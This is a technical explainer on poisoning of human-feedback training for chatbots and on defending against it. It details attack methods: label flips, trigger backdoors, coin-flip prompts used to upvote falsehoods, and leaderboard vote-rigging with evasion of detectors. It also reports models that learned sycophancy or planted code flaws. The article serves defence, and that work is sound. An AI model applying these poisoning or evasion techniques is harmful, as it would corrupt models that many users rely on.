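# Defending learning from human feedback against poisoned ratings: trust scores, down-weighting and reviewed batch updates

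## How models learn from feedback and how feedback is poisoned

Learning from human feedback means training AI models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Chatbot companies use it after a much larger first stage of training on text, mainly to make the models more helpful and less harmful. The judgements come from annotators paid to compare answers and from users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beneath an answer. Feedback poisoning means deliberately giving false ratings or comparisons to change what a model trained on them does. For example, a rater might approve a false claim about a company's finances so that the next version of the model repeats it to all users. Most of the difficulty of defending against this comes from what happens to each rating between when it is given and when the model is trained on it.

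### From the screen to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking gives a set of preference pairs, which are two answers to one prompt with a label showing which one the rater preferred. Ranking four answers produces 6 pairs, and ranking nine produces 36. OpenAI used rankings for 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. It then trained the main model to write answers that score well.

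A user's tap carries less information and arrives less often. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline at Meta that uses the heart emojis people can attach to its chatbot's answers. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. The team collected a million examples, oversampled those with hearts until they made up a tenth of the set, and trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They combined its scores with those of two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the baseline. It also wrote "bye" in 2.8% of its answers, up from 0.7%, because users tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation.

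Meta's chatbot learned to keep saying goodbye, which nobody there wanted, because the ratings used to train it favoured goodbyes. It would have learned a habit that someone had deliberately planted in the ratings in the same way. Han and colleagues call user feedback "occasionally adversarial", yet they kept the adversarial examples in the training set and relied on the safety reward to counter any push towards unsafe answers. That may work for dangerous content, but it is hard to see how it would stop a falsehood that looks harmless.

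According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a user who gives an answer a thumbs up or down also allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even after opting out of training in general. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores such conversations for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before it uses the feedback. This protects privacy, but a defence that scores accounts needs a way to link ratings from the same account, even if only through a pseudonym.

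### From a reward to the model's parameters

To turn labels into scores, training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired contests. It gives every answer a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b at

P(a beats b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' labels as probable as possible. For a pair with winner w and loser l, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is −log σ(r_w − r_l). It is close to zero if the model scores the winner far above the loser, and large if the label contradicts the scores.

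The main model then learns to produce high-scoring answers, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as, which the literature calls the reference model. A parameter β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the separate reward model. The best possible main model under this penalty gives each answer its reference probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Read backwards, that equation recovers the reward from the main model itself. Write h for the logarithm of an answer's probability under the main model divided by its probability under the reference model. The implied reward is then βh, plus a term that is the same for both answers and cancels. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains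 the main model directly on the pairs:

ℓ = −log σ(βh_w − βh_l).

Training on each pair raises the probability of its labelled winner and lowers that of its loser. The size of the update is proportional to σ(βh_l − βh_w), which grows the more the model's current preference contradicts the label. A false label therefore has more effect when the model more strongly favours the right answer. If the model already favours the better answer by three points, a correct label has a weight of 0.05, while a label flip, meaning a pair whose winner and loser someone has swapped, has a weight of 0.95 in the opposite direction.

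A single thumb has no second answer to compare with. For this case Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which needs to know only whether an answer was desirable. It compares h with a reference point z₀, roughly the average of h over the model's own answers, and uses the losses

- λ_D · [1 − σ(β(h − z₀))] for an answer with a thumbs up,
- λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − h))] for an answer with a thumbs down.

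KTO differs from DPO in how it treats surprising labels. In KTO, a label has less influence on training when it fits the model very well or contradicts it very strongly, so KTO partly ignores ratings that look like mistakes. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage with noisy feedback, but acknowledge that the model may also ignore examples that are difficult but correctly labeled.

All these losses have the same outer form. With θ for the model's parameters, N for the number of ratings and ℓ_i for the loss on rating i,

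L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ_i(θ).

Every rating adds one term to the loss, and every term counts the same no matter who gave the rating. A defence can change this by multiplying each term ℓ_i by a weight w_i, where 1 means full trust and 0 removes the rating. Some training losses already use weights for other purposes, but those weights don't depend on who the rater was. OpenAI's 2022 loss divided each ranking's contribution by its number of pairs, so that a ranking of nine answers did not count six times as much as a ranking of four. KTO has two λ's that let a team balance scarce thumbs up against plentiful thumbs down.

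### Who can poison feedback

A paid annotator usually works on prompts that someone else has chosen, but supplies many labels. If OpenAI's contractors had split the 33,000 prompts evenly, with one ranking per prompt, each contractor would have ranked about 800. *GREAT* (2025) assumes such an "annotator-level adversary", who alters a small share of the preference pairs so that the trained model turns harmful on one natural class of prompts, in this case angry and violent ones, and behaves normally on others. The company has some advantages against this attacker because it knows who the annotators are, can test them before hiring, and can give the same pair to several of them.

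An ordinary user chooses the prompt and the rating, but the model writes the answer, so an attacker can approve a false sentence only if the model produces it. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to make this happen. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and reply with one of two supplied sentences, one true and one false, then presses thumbs up when the false one appears. GPT-5 gave the false sentence in 43% of trials and a much smaller model, Qwen 2.5-7B, in 47%. The coin matters because a model simply told to give the false sentence would already do so with near certainty, and under the training loss a thumbs up could then raise that probability very little. What the model learned from these prompts carried over to plain questions about the same subject. In one multiple-choice test, the rate at which it chose a false statement rose from 5%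 to as much as 65%.

An intruder, an employee or a dataset supplier who can alter the stored data can poison it without an account or contract as a rater. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, define an attack in which the attacker chooses any pairs, up to K out of N, and swaps their labels. K is the poison budget, the largest number of poisoned ratings that a defence is built to withstand. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) similarly limits the attacker to changing labels, leaving prompts and answers as they were. Even under this restriction, an attacker who can see the whole dataset can pick the pairs whose flips will do the most damage. Each altered record also still carries the name of the honest person who made it, so a defence that scores accounts would blame that person.

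### Sixty accounts among twenty thousand

To see the problem a defender faces, suppose that 20,000 accounts give 100,000 ratings in one week. Sixty of the accounts are hostile, like the ordinary user described above, and all their ratings are about one topic.

| | Accounts | Ratings | Ratings on the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 19,940 | 99,400 | 400 |
| Hostile | 60 | 600 | 600 |
| All | 20,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

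Poisoned ratings make up 0.6% of all ratings but 60% of those on the topic. The hostile accounts don't stand out by volume either, since they give ten ratings each and honest users average about five. The attackers also benefit because honest users rarely rate anything. At the rate Meta saw for hearts, one per thousand messages, it would take about 400,000 answers on the topic to collect 400 honest ratings. The attackers need only about 600 answers because they rate every one they get.

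The formulas give a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose each rating on the topic compares an accurate answer a with a false answer b, and honest users always choose a while hostile users always choose b. The labels then favour a in 40% of cases, and the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put a behind b by log(600/400), or 0.41 points. The main model enlarges this small gap. Since each answer's probability grows with e^(r/β), the odds of the false answer rise by a factor of 1.5^(1/β), which is about 58 at β = 0.1. Ethayarajh and colleagues derive the same dependence on β for DPO when preferences contradict each other. The factor of 58 assumes idealised training, run to completion, with a model that can set the probability of each answer separately. Real training stops sooner, and real models share parameters between topics. Still, the 99,000 ratings on other subjects do not enter the calculation,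 so the hostile share that matters here is much closer to 60% than to 0.6%.

### Honest ratings that resemble poison

Looking for wrong labels would not be enough to identify the 600 ratings, because honest raters also produce many wrong labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement even between labelers who understood the task in the same way and were trying to be consistent, partly because many pairs have no clear right answer. In the 2022 OpenAI project, the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) provides rare evidence of how much disagreement is plain error. Researchers comparing summaries agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the pairs they had discussed. Discussion apparently corrected many mistakes, although colleagues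 can also talk each other into agreeing.

Random error of this sort does limited harm. If 27% of honest labels on a topic were wrong by chance, the accurate answer would still lead, though by only one point. Removing noisy labels can even be a mistake. The summarization researchers found that their attempts at filtering generally made the reward model less accurate, and that keeping low-confidence labels was better than dropping them. When a defence treats an honest rating as suspect, that is a false positive, and it loses useful information.

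Unlike random errors, poisoned ratings all push in the same direction, but so do some honest ratings. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists systematic differences between annotators as an ordinary source of noise, along with hard items and a shortage of experts. People who share a conviction will rate alike without coordinating. Under the definition used here, a sincere rating is not poison, even if it is mistaken.

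The best-documented case is that raters like answers that agree with them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data in which people tended to prefer answers that matched their own views. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze how this preference affects the model, using prompts in which the user reveals a false belief. If the learned reward is higher on average for answers that endorse the belief than for answers that correct it, even light training on that reward makes the model endorse false beliefs more often. A bias like this in a reward from an answer-checking program means that somebody wrote the check badly, but in a reward learned from people it may accurately reflect what they liked.

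OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) lists a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of several likely contributors to this one-directional shift, and mentions no attacker.

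Even a cleverer statistical method often cannot separate the hostile 600 from the honest 400 using the ratings alone. Suppose a second week produces the same table, but answer b is true, 600 honest ratings correct a real mistake in the model, and 400 hostile ones defend it. The ratings are identical, but the right response is the opposite. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) bases an impossibility theorem on this exchange of roles. The written proof keeps honest raters in the minority in both cases, and the two sets of ratings it constructs do not match. The argument does hold if honest raters are the minority in the first case and the majority in the second, which is the uncertainty a team would face. A team that knew honest raters were the majority on every topic could take a vote, but on a topic with 400 honest ratings a week, sixty accounts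 are enough to make that assumption false.

### Where defences can act

A defence therefore needs information from outside the ratings, which a team can bring in at several stages. Before collecting anything, the team can estimate how much poison would do harm, and so how large a K to plan for. At collection, it can record which account and session (one continuous stretch of use by one account) each rating came from, and limit how many ratings each may contribute. It can use those records to compute a trust score, a number that estimates how reliable the ratings from an account, annotator or session are. Audits provide the outside information missing from the two identical weeks by producing audited labels, whose correct value reviewers have established independently of the raters. Consistency checks test whether a rating fits the content it judges, the rater's own words or other judgements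 of similar content. Down-weighting then multiplies a suspect rating's term in the loss by a w_i below one. Finally, the team can gather feedback into an update batch, a fixed set that it freezes, reviews and then trains on as a unit, instead of updating the model on each rating as it arrives.

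## Estimating how much poisoned feedback does harm

To choose a poison budget K, a team needs to know how many poisoned ratings would do harm and how many an attacker could supply. The supply depends on who can open an account and how often each account can rate. Experiments provide a rough idea of the harmful number, with results ranging from about 100 poisoned ratings to more than 10,000. Most of that spread seems to come from differences in what the attacker had access to and how much honest feedback counteracted the poisoned ratings.

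### Ordinary users with a thumbs-up button

Hillel and colleagues studied the attacker most relevant to user feedback, a user who controls only prompts and ratings. They used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 simulated ratings. Of these, 200 were poisoned to favour false claims about invented animals, and the other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users. As mentioned earlier, the model then chose a false statement on 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. With a different wording of the attacker's prompts, the figure reached only 51%. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60%, so a routine benchmark would not have revealed the harm.

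They also tried false financial news. Zephyr already chose the false headline 34% of the time before any poisoning, and this rose to 81% with 200 poisoned ratings among 2,000. A hundred poisoned ratings were enough for a statistically significant effect. When the researchers diluted those hundred with 10,000 clean ratings, so that poison made up 1% of the data, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, 39 points more than before poisoning.

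The attack had a much smaller effect under DPO. With the same prompts and the same 200 poisoned examples in 2,000, the multiple-choice figure was 11%, and 5% of open-ended answers contained false claims. It is unclear from the paper whether 11% is the final rate or the increase. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to KTO's, which is hard to reconcile with KTO's 65%. They kept the DPO settings as close to the KTO settings as they could, so the attack might have a larger or smaller effect in a run tuned for DPO.

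Multiple-choice questions also make the attack look more effective than it would be in ordinary use, since people mostly ask chatbots open questions. When the researchers removed the options, the model still wrote code with a planted security flaw in 60% of its answers, after the same 200 poisoned ratings in 2,000. For invented animals and false news, however, it went back to its old answers in every standard configuration, including one with 2,000 poisoned ratings among 5,000. False claims appeared only in a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned ratings among 10,000, in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned both the safe and the unsafe way to write the code, so the ratings only had to shift it towards one of them, whereas a new "fact" has to replace something it has already learned.

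For the open-ended tests, the team cut the learning rate to a fifth and trained for three passes over the data instead of one, because the model would otherwise have collapsed. Some of the gap between the two kinds of test may therefore come from the training rather than the form of the question. When the researchers instead put poisoned examples straight into the training data, which ordinary users could not do, the model repeated the false claims in 93% of open-ended answers. So KTO can train a model to state false claims in open-ended answers, but users who can only rate what the model writes seem to need far more ratings to cause this.

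For a team choosing K, the number of poisoned ratings needed to do harm therefore depends on the type of harm. A few hundred may be enough to make a coding assistant careless. Getting a model to volunteer a false fact took thousands in the same experiments, at least with this model and these settings.

### Attackers with more access

Earlier experiments mostly gave the attacker powers that no ordinary user has. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) let the attacker add complete preference pairs to a public dataset. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) modelled a dishonest annotator who could only flip labels. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) and *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) looked mainly at backdoors, behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, called a trigger.

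| Study | Attacker's access | Model | Poison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Adds pairs and writes their answers | FLAN-T5 XXL (11 billion parameters) | 3,500 pairs added to 349,000 (1%), or 2,000 added to 44,000 (4.6%) | 18 of 24 attempts to make the model praise or disparage a named company or group succeeded |
| Wang and colleagues | Flips labels | LLaMA-7B | 5% of 330,000 pairs, about 16,500 | Longer answers than the clean model's on 73% of prompts, against 57% for randomly chosen flips |
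| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Flips labels, adds a trigger, inspects a trained model | Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma (7 billion each) | 0.5% of 42,537 pairs, about 212 | Harmful answers after the trigger, at a level that otherwise took 4–5% of the data |
| Fu and colleagues | Rewrites answers, adds a trigger | 22 open models (0.5 to 32 billion) | 3% of pairs | Mentions of a chosen name after the trigger rose by between 0.7 and 82 percentage points, depending on the model |

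The attack in the third row used 212 pairs, far fewer than the 16,500 in the second, because it met almost no conflicting honest labels. A trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in honest data, so no honest label contradicts what the attacker attaches to it. Every answer has a length, so thousands of honest labels influence what the model learns about length. Pathmanathan and colleagues saw the same difference within a single dataset. Without a trigger, even carefully chosen flips had to cover 25% of the pairs, more than 10,000, to do as much damage as random flips covering 50%.

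The figure of 212 also assumes an attacker who can study a model trained on the clean data and pick the most damaging pairs. Picking pairs this way cut the attacker's work by roughly nine-tenths, but the selected pairs didn't transfer well between models. The best pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma, which shared 22% of theirs with each other. An intruder or employee with access to the company's own data and model could select pairs this way, but an ordinary user could not.

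The harm also depends on how the model is trained. With 0.5% of the pairs poisoned, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers to triggered prompts at 2.1 out of 5 after two passes over the data and 3.4 after five. Lowering β, which weakens the penalty on drift, also made the attack stronger. Different models can respond quite differently to the same poison. In tests by Fu and colleagues, Yi-1.5-9B barely changed, while Qwen-1.5-14B became the most vulnerable of the 22 models. Size gave no reliable protection, since larger models were more vulnerable in the Qwen-2.5 family but less vulnerable in the Yi-1.5 family. Of four other training losses tried in place of DPO, the most effective lowered the average success of a related attack from 30 points to 23.

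*Best-of-Venom* tested poisoned feedback in pipelines with a separate reward model. In each round, the team sampled 32 answers to each prompt, used the poisoned reward model to pick the best, and trained the main model on those picks. In most cases, a single round doubled how often the model produced what the attacker wanted. In 10 of the 12 cases where the attacker wanted praise for a company or group, at least 95% of answers contained it after three rounds, even when the prompt was unrelated to that company or group. Attempts to spread criticism often failed. The reward model's accuracy on honest pairs changed by less than a point throughout, so checking it would not have exposed the poison.

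### Does the count or the share matter?

Most of these studies report poison as a percentage, but *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the attacks it tested needed about the same number of poisoned samples however large the dataset was. Collecting more feedback may therefore not protect a company against such attacks, because the attacker doesn't have to supply more poison to keep up.

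The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The pattern held in fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. None of these experiments involved ratings, and Anthropic, which took part in the work, describes the pretraining result as applying to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The results do agree with what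 Hillel and colleagues found when they diluted a hundred poisoned ratings with 10,000 clean ones.

Fu and colleagues, by contrast, found a close relationship between the share of poison and its effect. As they raised the share from 0.01% to 5%, the logarithm of how often the model mentioned the chosen name rose almost linearly. But their dataset had a fixed size, so doubling the share also doubled the number of poisoned examples, and we can't tell from this result which of the two was responsible.

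The theoretical case for the share rests on Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*. They analysed an attacker who knows everything about the training, adds any pairs he likes and wants to turn the model into a specific target. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* summarises their result as proof that the poison needed grows in proportion to the original dataset. In a later paper, Yang and colleagues write only that a large poisoned set "may be needed", and the weaker wording is the right one. The theorems in which the number grows with the dataset are upper bounds. They guarantee that so many pairs will be enough, and leave open whether fewer would do. For DPO there is also a lower bound, which is roughly

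pairs needed ≥ 3.6 · λ · D² − n,

where n is the number of honest pairs, D is the distance between the target's parameters and those of the reference model (less a small tolerance), and λ is the strength of an extra penalty on moving away from the reference model. If there is little honest data, a distant target does take many poisoned pairs. But n enters with a minus sign. With enough honest data the bound falls below zero and rules nothing out, so it cannot show that a bigger dataset is safer.

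*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* itself contains a more useful result, for an attacker who flips existing labels. In a simplified version of DPO, flipping one pair shifts the gradient (the direction and size of the training update, here summed over all pairs) by a fixed amount no larger than 2β. Let g be the gradient on the honest data, measured at the model the attacker wants. It is the force with which the honest data would pull the model away from that point, and the flips have to cancel it:

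number of flips ≥ |g| / (2β).

No attack limited to K flips can succeed if g is large enough compared with their greatest possible combined effect. In the paper's tests on real preference data, the attacks needed only 7 flips among 50 pairs, or 10 among 401, but the researchers had picked targets that exactly those numbers of flips would reach. The tests therefore show that an attacker can find the right pairs quickly, but not that seven flips are usually enough.

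The same reasoning, applied to a single topic, settles much of the dispute. Suppose n honest pairs all prefer an accurate answer to a false one, and the attacker wants the model to be indifferent between the two. At indifference, the model gives each answer a 50% chance of winning, so each honest pair pulls with half the force that flipping it would supply. The attacker therefore has to flip n/2 pairs, ignoring the penalty λ. Pairs on other topics drop out of the sum, however many there are, because the attacker is willing to leave those topics where honest training would put them. With 400 honest pairs on the topic, the attacker needs 200 flips. An attacker who can only add false pairs needs 400, because a flip also removes an honest label.

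So honest feedback dilutes poison only when it is on the same topic. Both experiments that support a constant number of poisoned examples varied only the amount of unrelated feedback. Hillel and colleagues took their clean ratings from a general dataset, and attribute the weak dilution to those ratings pulling in other directions. In their fine-tuning tests, Souly and colleagues added harmless instructions but always kept the number of refusals to harmful requests equal to the number of poisoned examples. When nothing on the topic contradicts the poison, the attacker needs only enough examples for the model to learn the behaviour, which took between 100 and 250 in these experiments. When honest ratings contradict it, the attacker needs more examples as the number of those ratings grows. This is an inference from studies with different models and aims, and none of them directly varied the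 amount of honest feedback on the poisoned topic, which would be an inexpensive and valuable experiment.

### What small open models leave unknown

All the experiments with poisoned preferences used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Hillel and colleagues trained theirs in under an hour by adjusting a small set of added parameters, and note that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate. They also tested GPT-5, but did not train it on the attacker's approvals. Souly and colleagues came closest to testing commercial training. They poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with similar results, but used example answers rather than ratings.

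The direction of the difference is also hard to predict. Combining users' ratings with other rewards, as Meta did, could weaken a poisoned signal. Repeated optimisation against a reward model could strengthen it, as it did in *Best-of-Venom*. Companies also train their models further after any one round of feedback. Souly and colleagues found in one of their pretraining tests that further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, but they did not test whether backdoors survive realistic safety training.

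A figure such as 100 is therefore a starting point, and a team should replace it with its own measurement. It can train several copies of its model with its usual loss and settings, each on feedback with a larger known number of false ratings, and see how many it takes to change the answers. It should test the copies on both open-ended and multiple-choice questions, because the two gave very different results for Zephyr.

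### Setting K topic by topic

Since unrelated ratings offer little protection, K should be a number of ratings per topic rather than a percentage of all feedback. A team could set it as follows.

1. Divide the feedback into topics narrow enough that the ratings within each bear on the same claims or habits, and mark the topics where a changed answer could hurt someone.
2. For each marked topic, count the honest ratings that a single training run is likely to include. If the run pools four weeks of feedback, an attacker also has four weeks.
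3. Estimate the smallest harmful number, starting from 100 and replacing it with the result of the team's own tests.
4. Estimate the attacker's supply, which is the number of accounts one attacker could plausibly control times the number of ratings each can give on the topic during that period.
5. If the supply is well below the harmful number, the topic needs no special defence. Otherwise set K equal to the supply.

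The last step uses the supply because an attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest amount that works. Both estimates will be rough. Setting K too high loses honest feedback and setting it too low lets an attack through, so the team should write down the assumptions behind K and revise them as it learns more.

In the example of 20,000 accounts, suppose the team guesses correctly that one attacker could run 60 accounts and give ten ratings from each in the week. The attacker could then give 600 ratings, six times the starting figure of 100, so K is 600. The topic has only 400 honest ratings, so a defence built for this K would have to cope with a hostile majority, which no method can do reliably from the ratings alone.

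A team that plans around a percentage of all feedback could easily miss this. It might allow for 1% to be poisoned, which is more than the true figure of 0.6%. If it applied the same rate to the 1,000 ratings on the topic, it would expect only ten poisoned ratings, but the attack adds 600.

The team could also cap the number of ratings each account can give on a topic. With a cap of two, the same 60 accounts could supply only 120 ratings. Assuming that few honest users rate the topic more than twice, about 400 honest ratings would remain, and the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores would put the accurate answer ahead by log(400/120), or 1.2 points. The topic would still need a defence, because 120 is above the starting figure of 100, but the defence could now rely on an honest majority. On a topic with 20 honest ratings a week, however, the 120 poisoned ratings would outnumber the honest ones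 six to one.

None of this arithmetic covers an intruder who can edit stored labels. Account limits do not stop such an attacker, who can cancel out the 400 honest ratings by flipping 200 of them. The team needs a separate K for this case, based on how many records someone could alter before anyone noticed.

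## Collecting feedback so that it can be traced and limited

A team can enforce a cap on ratings per account only if it records which account gave each rating, and the cap does little if one person can open hundreds of accounts for a few dollars. The team has to address both problems while collecting the feedback, because it can rarely reconstruct missing records afterwards.

### What to store with each rating

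A prompt, an answer and a thumb are enough to train on, but most defences need more than that.

| Field | Later steps that need it |
|---|---|
| Account | Caps on each account's ratings; trust scores |
| Session | Trust scores for single stretches of use, which can show that an account has changed hands |
| Time | Spotting bursts of ratings; deciding which ratings enter an update batch |
| Prompt | Sorting ratings into topics; finding near-duplicates; consistency checks |
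| Answer (both answers, for a comparison) | Audits and consistency checks, which have to judge what the rater saw |
| Model version | Telling an attack from an honest reaction to a faulty release |
| Route: who chose the item for rating, and with what probability | Separating items the rater picked from items the system assigned; correcting for uneven sampling |

The model version is easy to leave out of the log. If a new release gets a well-known fact wrong, hundreds of honest users may press thumbs down within an hour, and without the version number this would look much like a coordinated attack. It also helps to log the items that people saw but chose not to rate, for reasons given below.

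*MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a defence for AI agents that share stored memories, relies on similar records of who wrote each entry, how it arrived, whether anyone has verified it and which earlier entries it came from. The defence assumes that these records are genuine and was not tested against an attacker who forges them. Records attached to ratings have the same weakness, because an attacker can make an app on his own device report anything. The company's servers should therefore write the fields themselves. An intruder inside the company could still alter them, which is one reason to sign the records of each batch.

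### Capping what each account contributes

Google faced this problem with Gmail's spam filter well before chatbots. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Bursztein, a Google researcher, describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", hoping to shift what the filter learned. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein recommends preventing any small group of users or network addresses from supplying a large part of the training data, either by limiting how many examples each user can contribute or by giving a user's later examples less and less weight.

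The most basic limit on ratings is one vote per account and item, where a changed vote replaces the earlier one. The next is a cap per account and topic, like the cap of two in the previous section. A looser cap of three would cut the 600 ratings from the example's 60 hostile accounts to 180, and the accurate answer would lead by 0.8 points if all 400 honest ratings remained. The attacker would need 200 accounts to get back to 600 ratings.

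The period the cap covers also matters. If a training run pools four weeks of feedback and the cap resets every week, the attacker can supply 720 ratings against 1,600 honest ones, the same ratio as before. If the cap covers the whole run, the attacker can supply only 180. But the longer cap also discards every rating after the third from regular users with a lasting interest in the topic.

Bursztein also suggests decaying weights, which have a slightly different drawback. Suppose an account's first rating on a topic counts fully, its second counts as a half, its third as a third, and so on. Ten ratings then add up to 2.9, so the 60 accounts contribute 176, almost the same as under the cap of three. Every rating from an honest specialist still counts for something, but someone who rates the topic just twice contributes 1.5 ratings instead of 2.

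Caps work better if the team also removes near-duplicates, since an attacker who has found a prompt that works will want to reuse it with small changes. A program can compare the short runs of words in each pair of prompts and treat the two as one item when most of the runs match. Honest people also ask popular questions in almost the same words, so dropping repeats from a single account is safer than keeping only one rating across all accounts. Removing near-duplicates mostly stops only careless attackers, because others can have a chatbot reword a prompt hundreds of times.

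### Letting the system choose what people rate

Another limit is to stop raters from choosing their target. The best evidence on this comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes it, the visitor writes a prompt, and the platform picks two models to answer it and reveals the models' names only after the vote. The votes need not train any model, but the ranking uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as a reward model.

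Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that hiding the names gives little protection. A simple classifier that counted the words in an answer could tell whether a chosen model had written it, with more than 95% accuracy for most models on the best prompts. The researchers then simulated attacks on a record of about 1.7 million real votes. Lifting the fifth-ranked model to fourth took only 322 votes, but the attacker had to submit about 18,000 prompts, because the model he wanted to promote rarely came up. They put the total cost of such an attack at

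⌈N/m⌉ · c_account + N · c_action + c_detector,

where N is the number of actions needed, m is the most that one account can take, and the c terms are the prices of an account, an action and the classifier. With no defences, only the last term matters, and it came to $440. (The site did have some defences, and its operators knew of no real attempts.) A cap lowers m. The 200 accounts in the example above are ⌈600/3⌉.

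To raise the cost of each action, Huang and colleagues suggest ignoring votes on prompts that have been used before. The attacker would then have to train a classifier for every new prompt, at about $2.20 each. This would add roughly $700 to the attack on fourth place if only the 322 votes needed new prompts, or $40,000 if all 18,000 attempts did. Both figures may be too high, because Min, Pang and colleagues (2025, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*) trained one classifier that told 25 models apart about 79% of the time, even on prompts that were not in its training data.

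Min and colleagues also found a way to use the votes that Huang's attacker wasted, those on matchups without his own model. In a Bradley-Terry ranking, every score depends on the others, so a vote between two other models can help the attacker's model. When the attacker knew which models were answering, 20,000 votes cast this way raised a model by about 10 places, compared with 4 for an attacker who acted only when his own model appeared.

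The two teams tested several ways to catch such voters, but attackers who adapted could evade most of them. Suspending anyone who cast the same vote 100 times in a row removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack, but an attacker can avoid suspension by varying his votes. A statistical test that compared each account's votes with those of ordinary users caught attackers who voted at random on the pairs they didn't care about, but not those who copied the public ranking on those pairs. In one of the stronger attacks, voting normally about a fifth of the time lowered the detection rate to 20% and reduced the attacker's gain by less than 15%. Huang and colleagues could catch the copiers by publishing a slightly scrambled ranking, but this made the ranking less accurate for everyone. Min and colleagues discarded votes that went strongly against a pair's past results, but their two best attacks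 still gained 6 and 7 places.

A later study is more worrying for chatbot feedback, because its attacker doesn't need to identify anything. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated people who vote honestly but choose prompts that suit one model. Prompts in Hungarian lifted one model from 33rd place to 18th. The platform drew the models at random, but the raters still chose the subject of their prompts, and an attacker who poisons feedback is targeting a particular subject.

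To take that choice away, the team has to assign whole items, with the prompt and answers already written. In the example, 1% of the week's rated items are on the attacked topic. If the system assigned items at random, the 60 accounts' 600 ratings would include about six on the topic, and the attacker would need some 6,000 accounts to give 600. This holds only if raters cannot skip freely. An attacker who can look through 60,000 items and rate only the 600 on the topic still needs just 60 accounts. Fleisig and colleagues therefore advise against letting people view many comparisons without voting, and the team should count skipped items.

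Companies that use paid annotators already assign items to them. This is harder with ordinary users, because the company would have to show them other people's prompts, and they would often have to judge answers without knowing what the person asking wanted. A compromise is to invite users to rate a random one in twenty of the answers they receive, and to train mainly on those invited ratings. An attacker could still choose the subject, but would need about 12,000 answers, rather than 600, to get 600 invitations. The route field distinguishes invited ratings from uninvited ones. It should also store the probability of selection, so that the team can correct for sampling some items more often than others, as Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* says the site does for its models.

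Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of prompts in one language cannot dominate a ranking. This suits a leaderboard better than training, because equal weights would give a rare topic, where a few accounts can outvote everyone else, as much influence as a common one.

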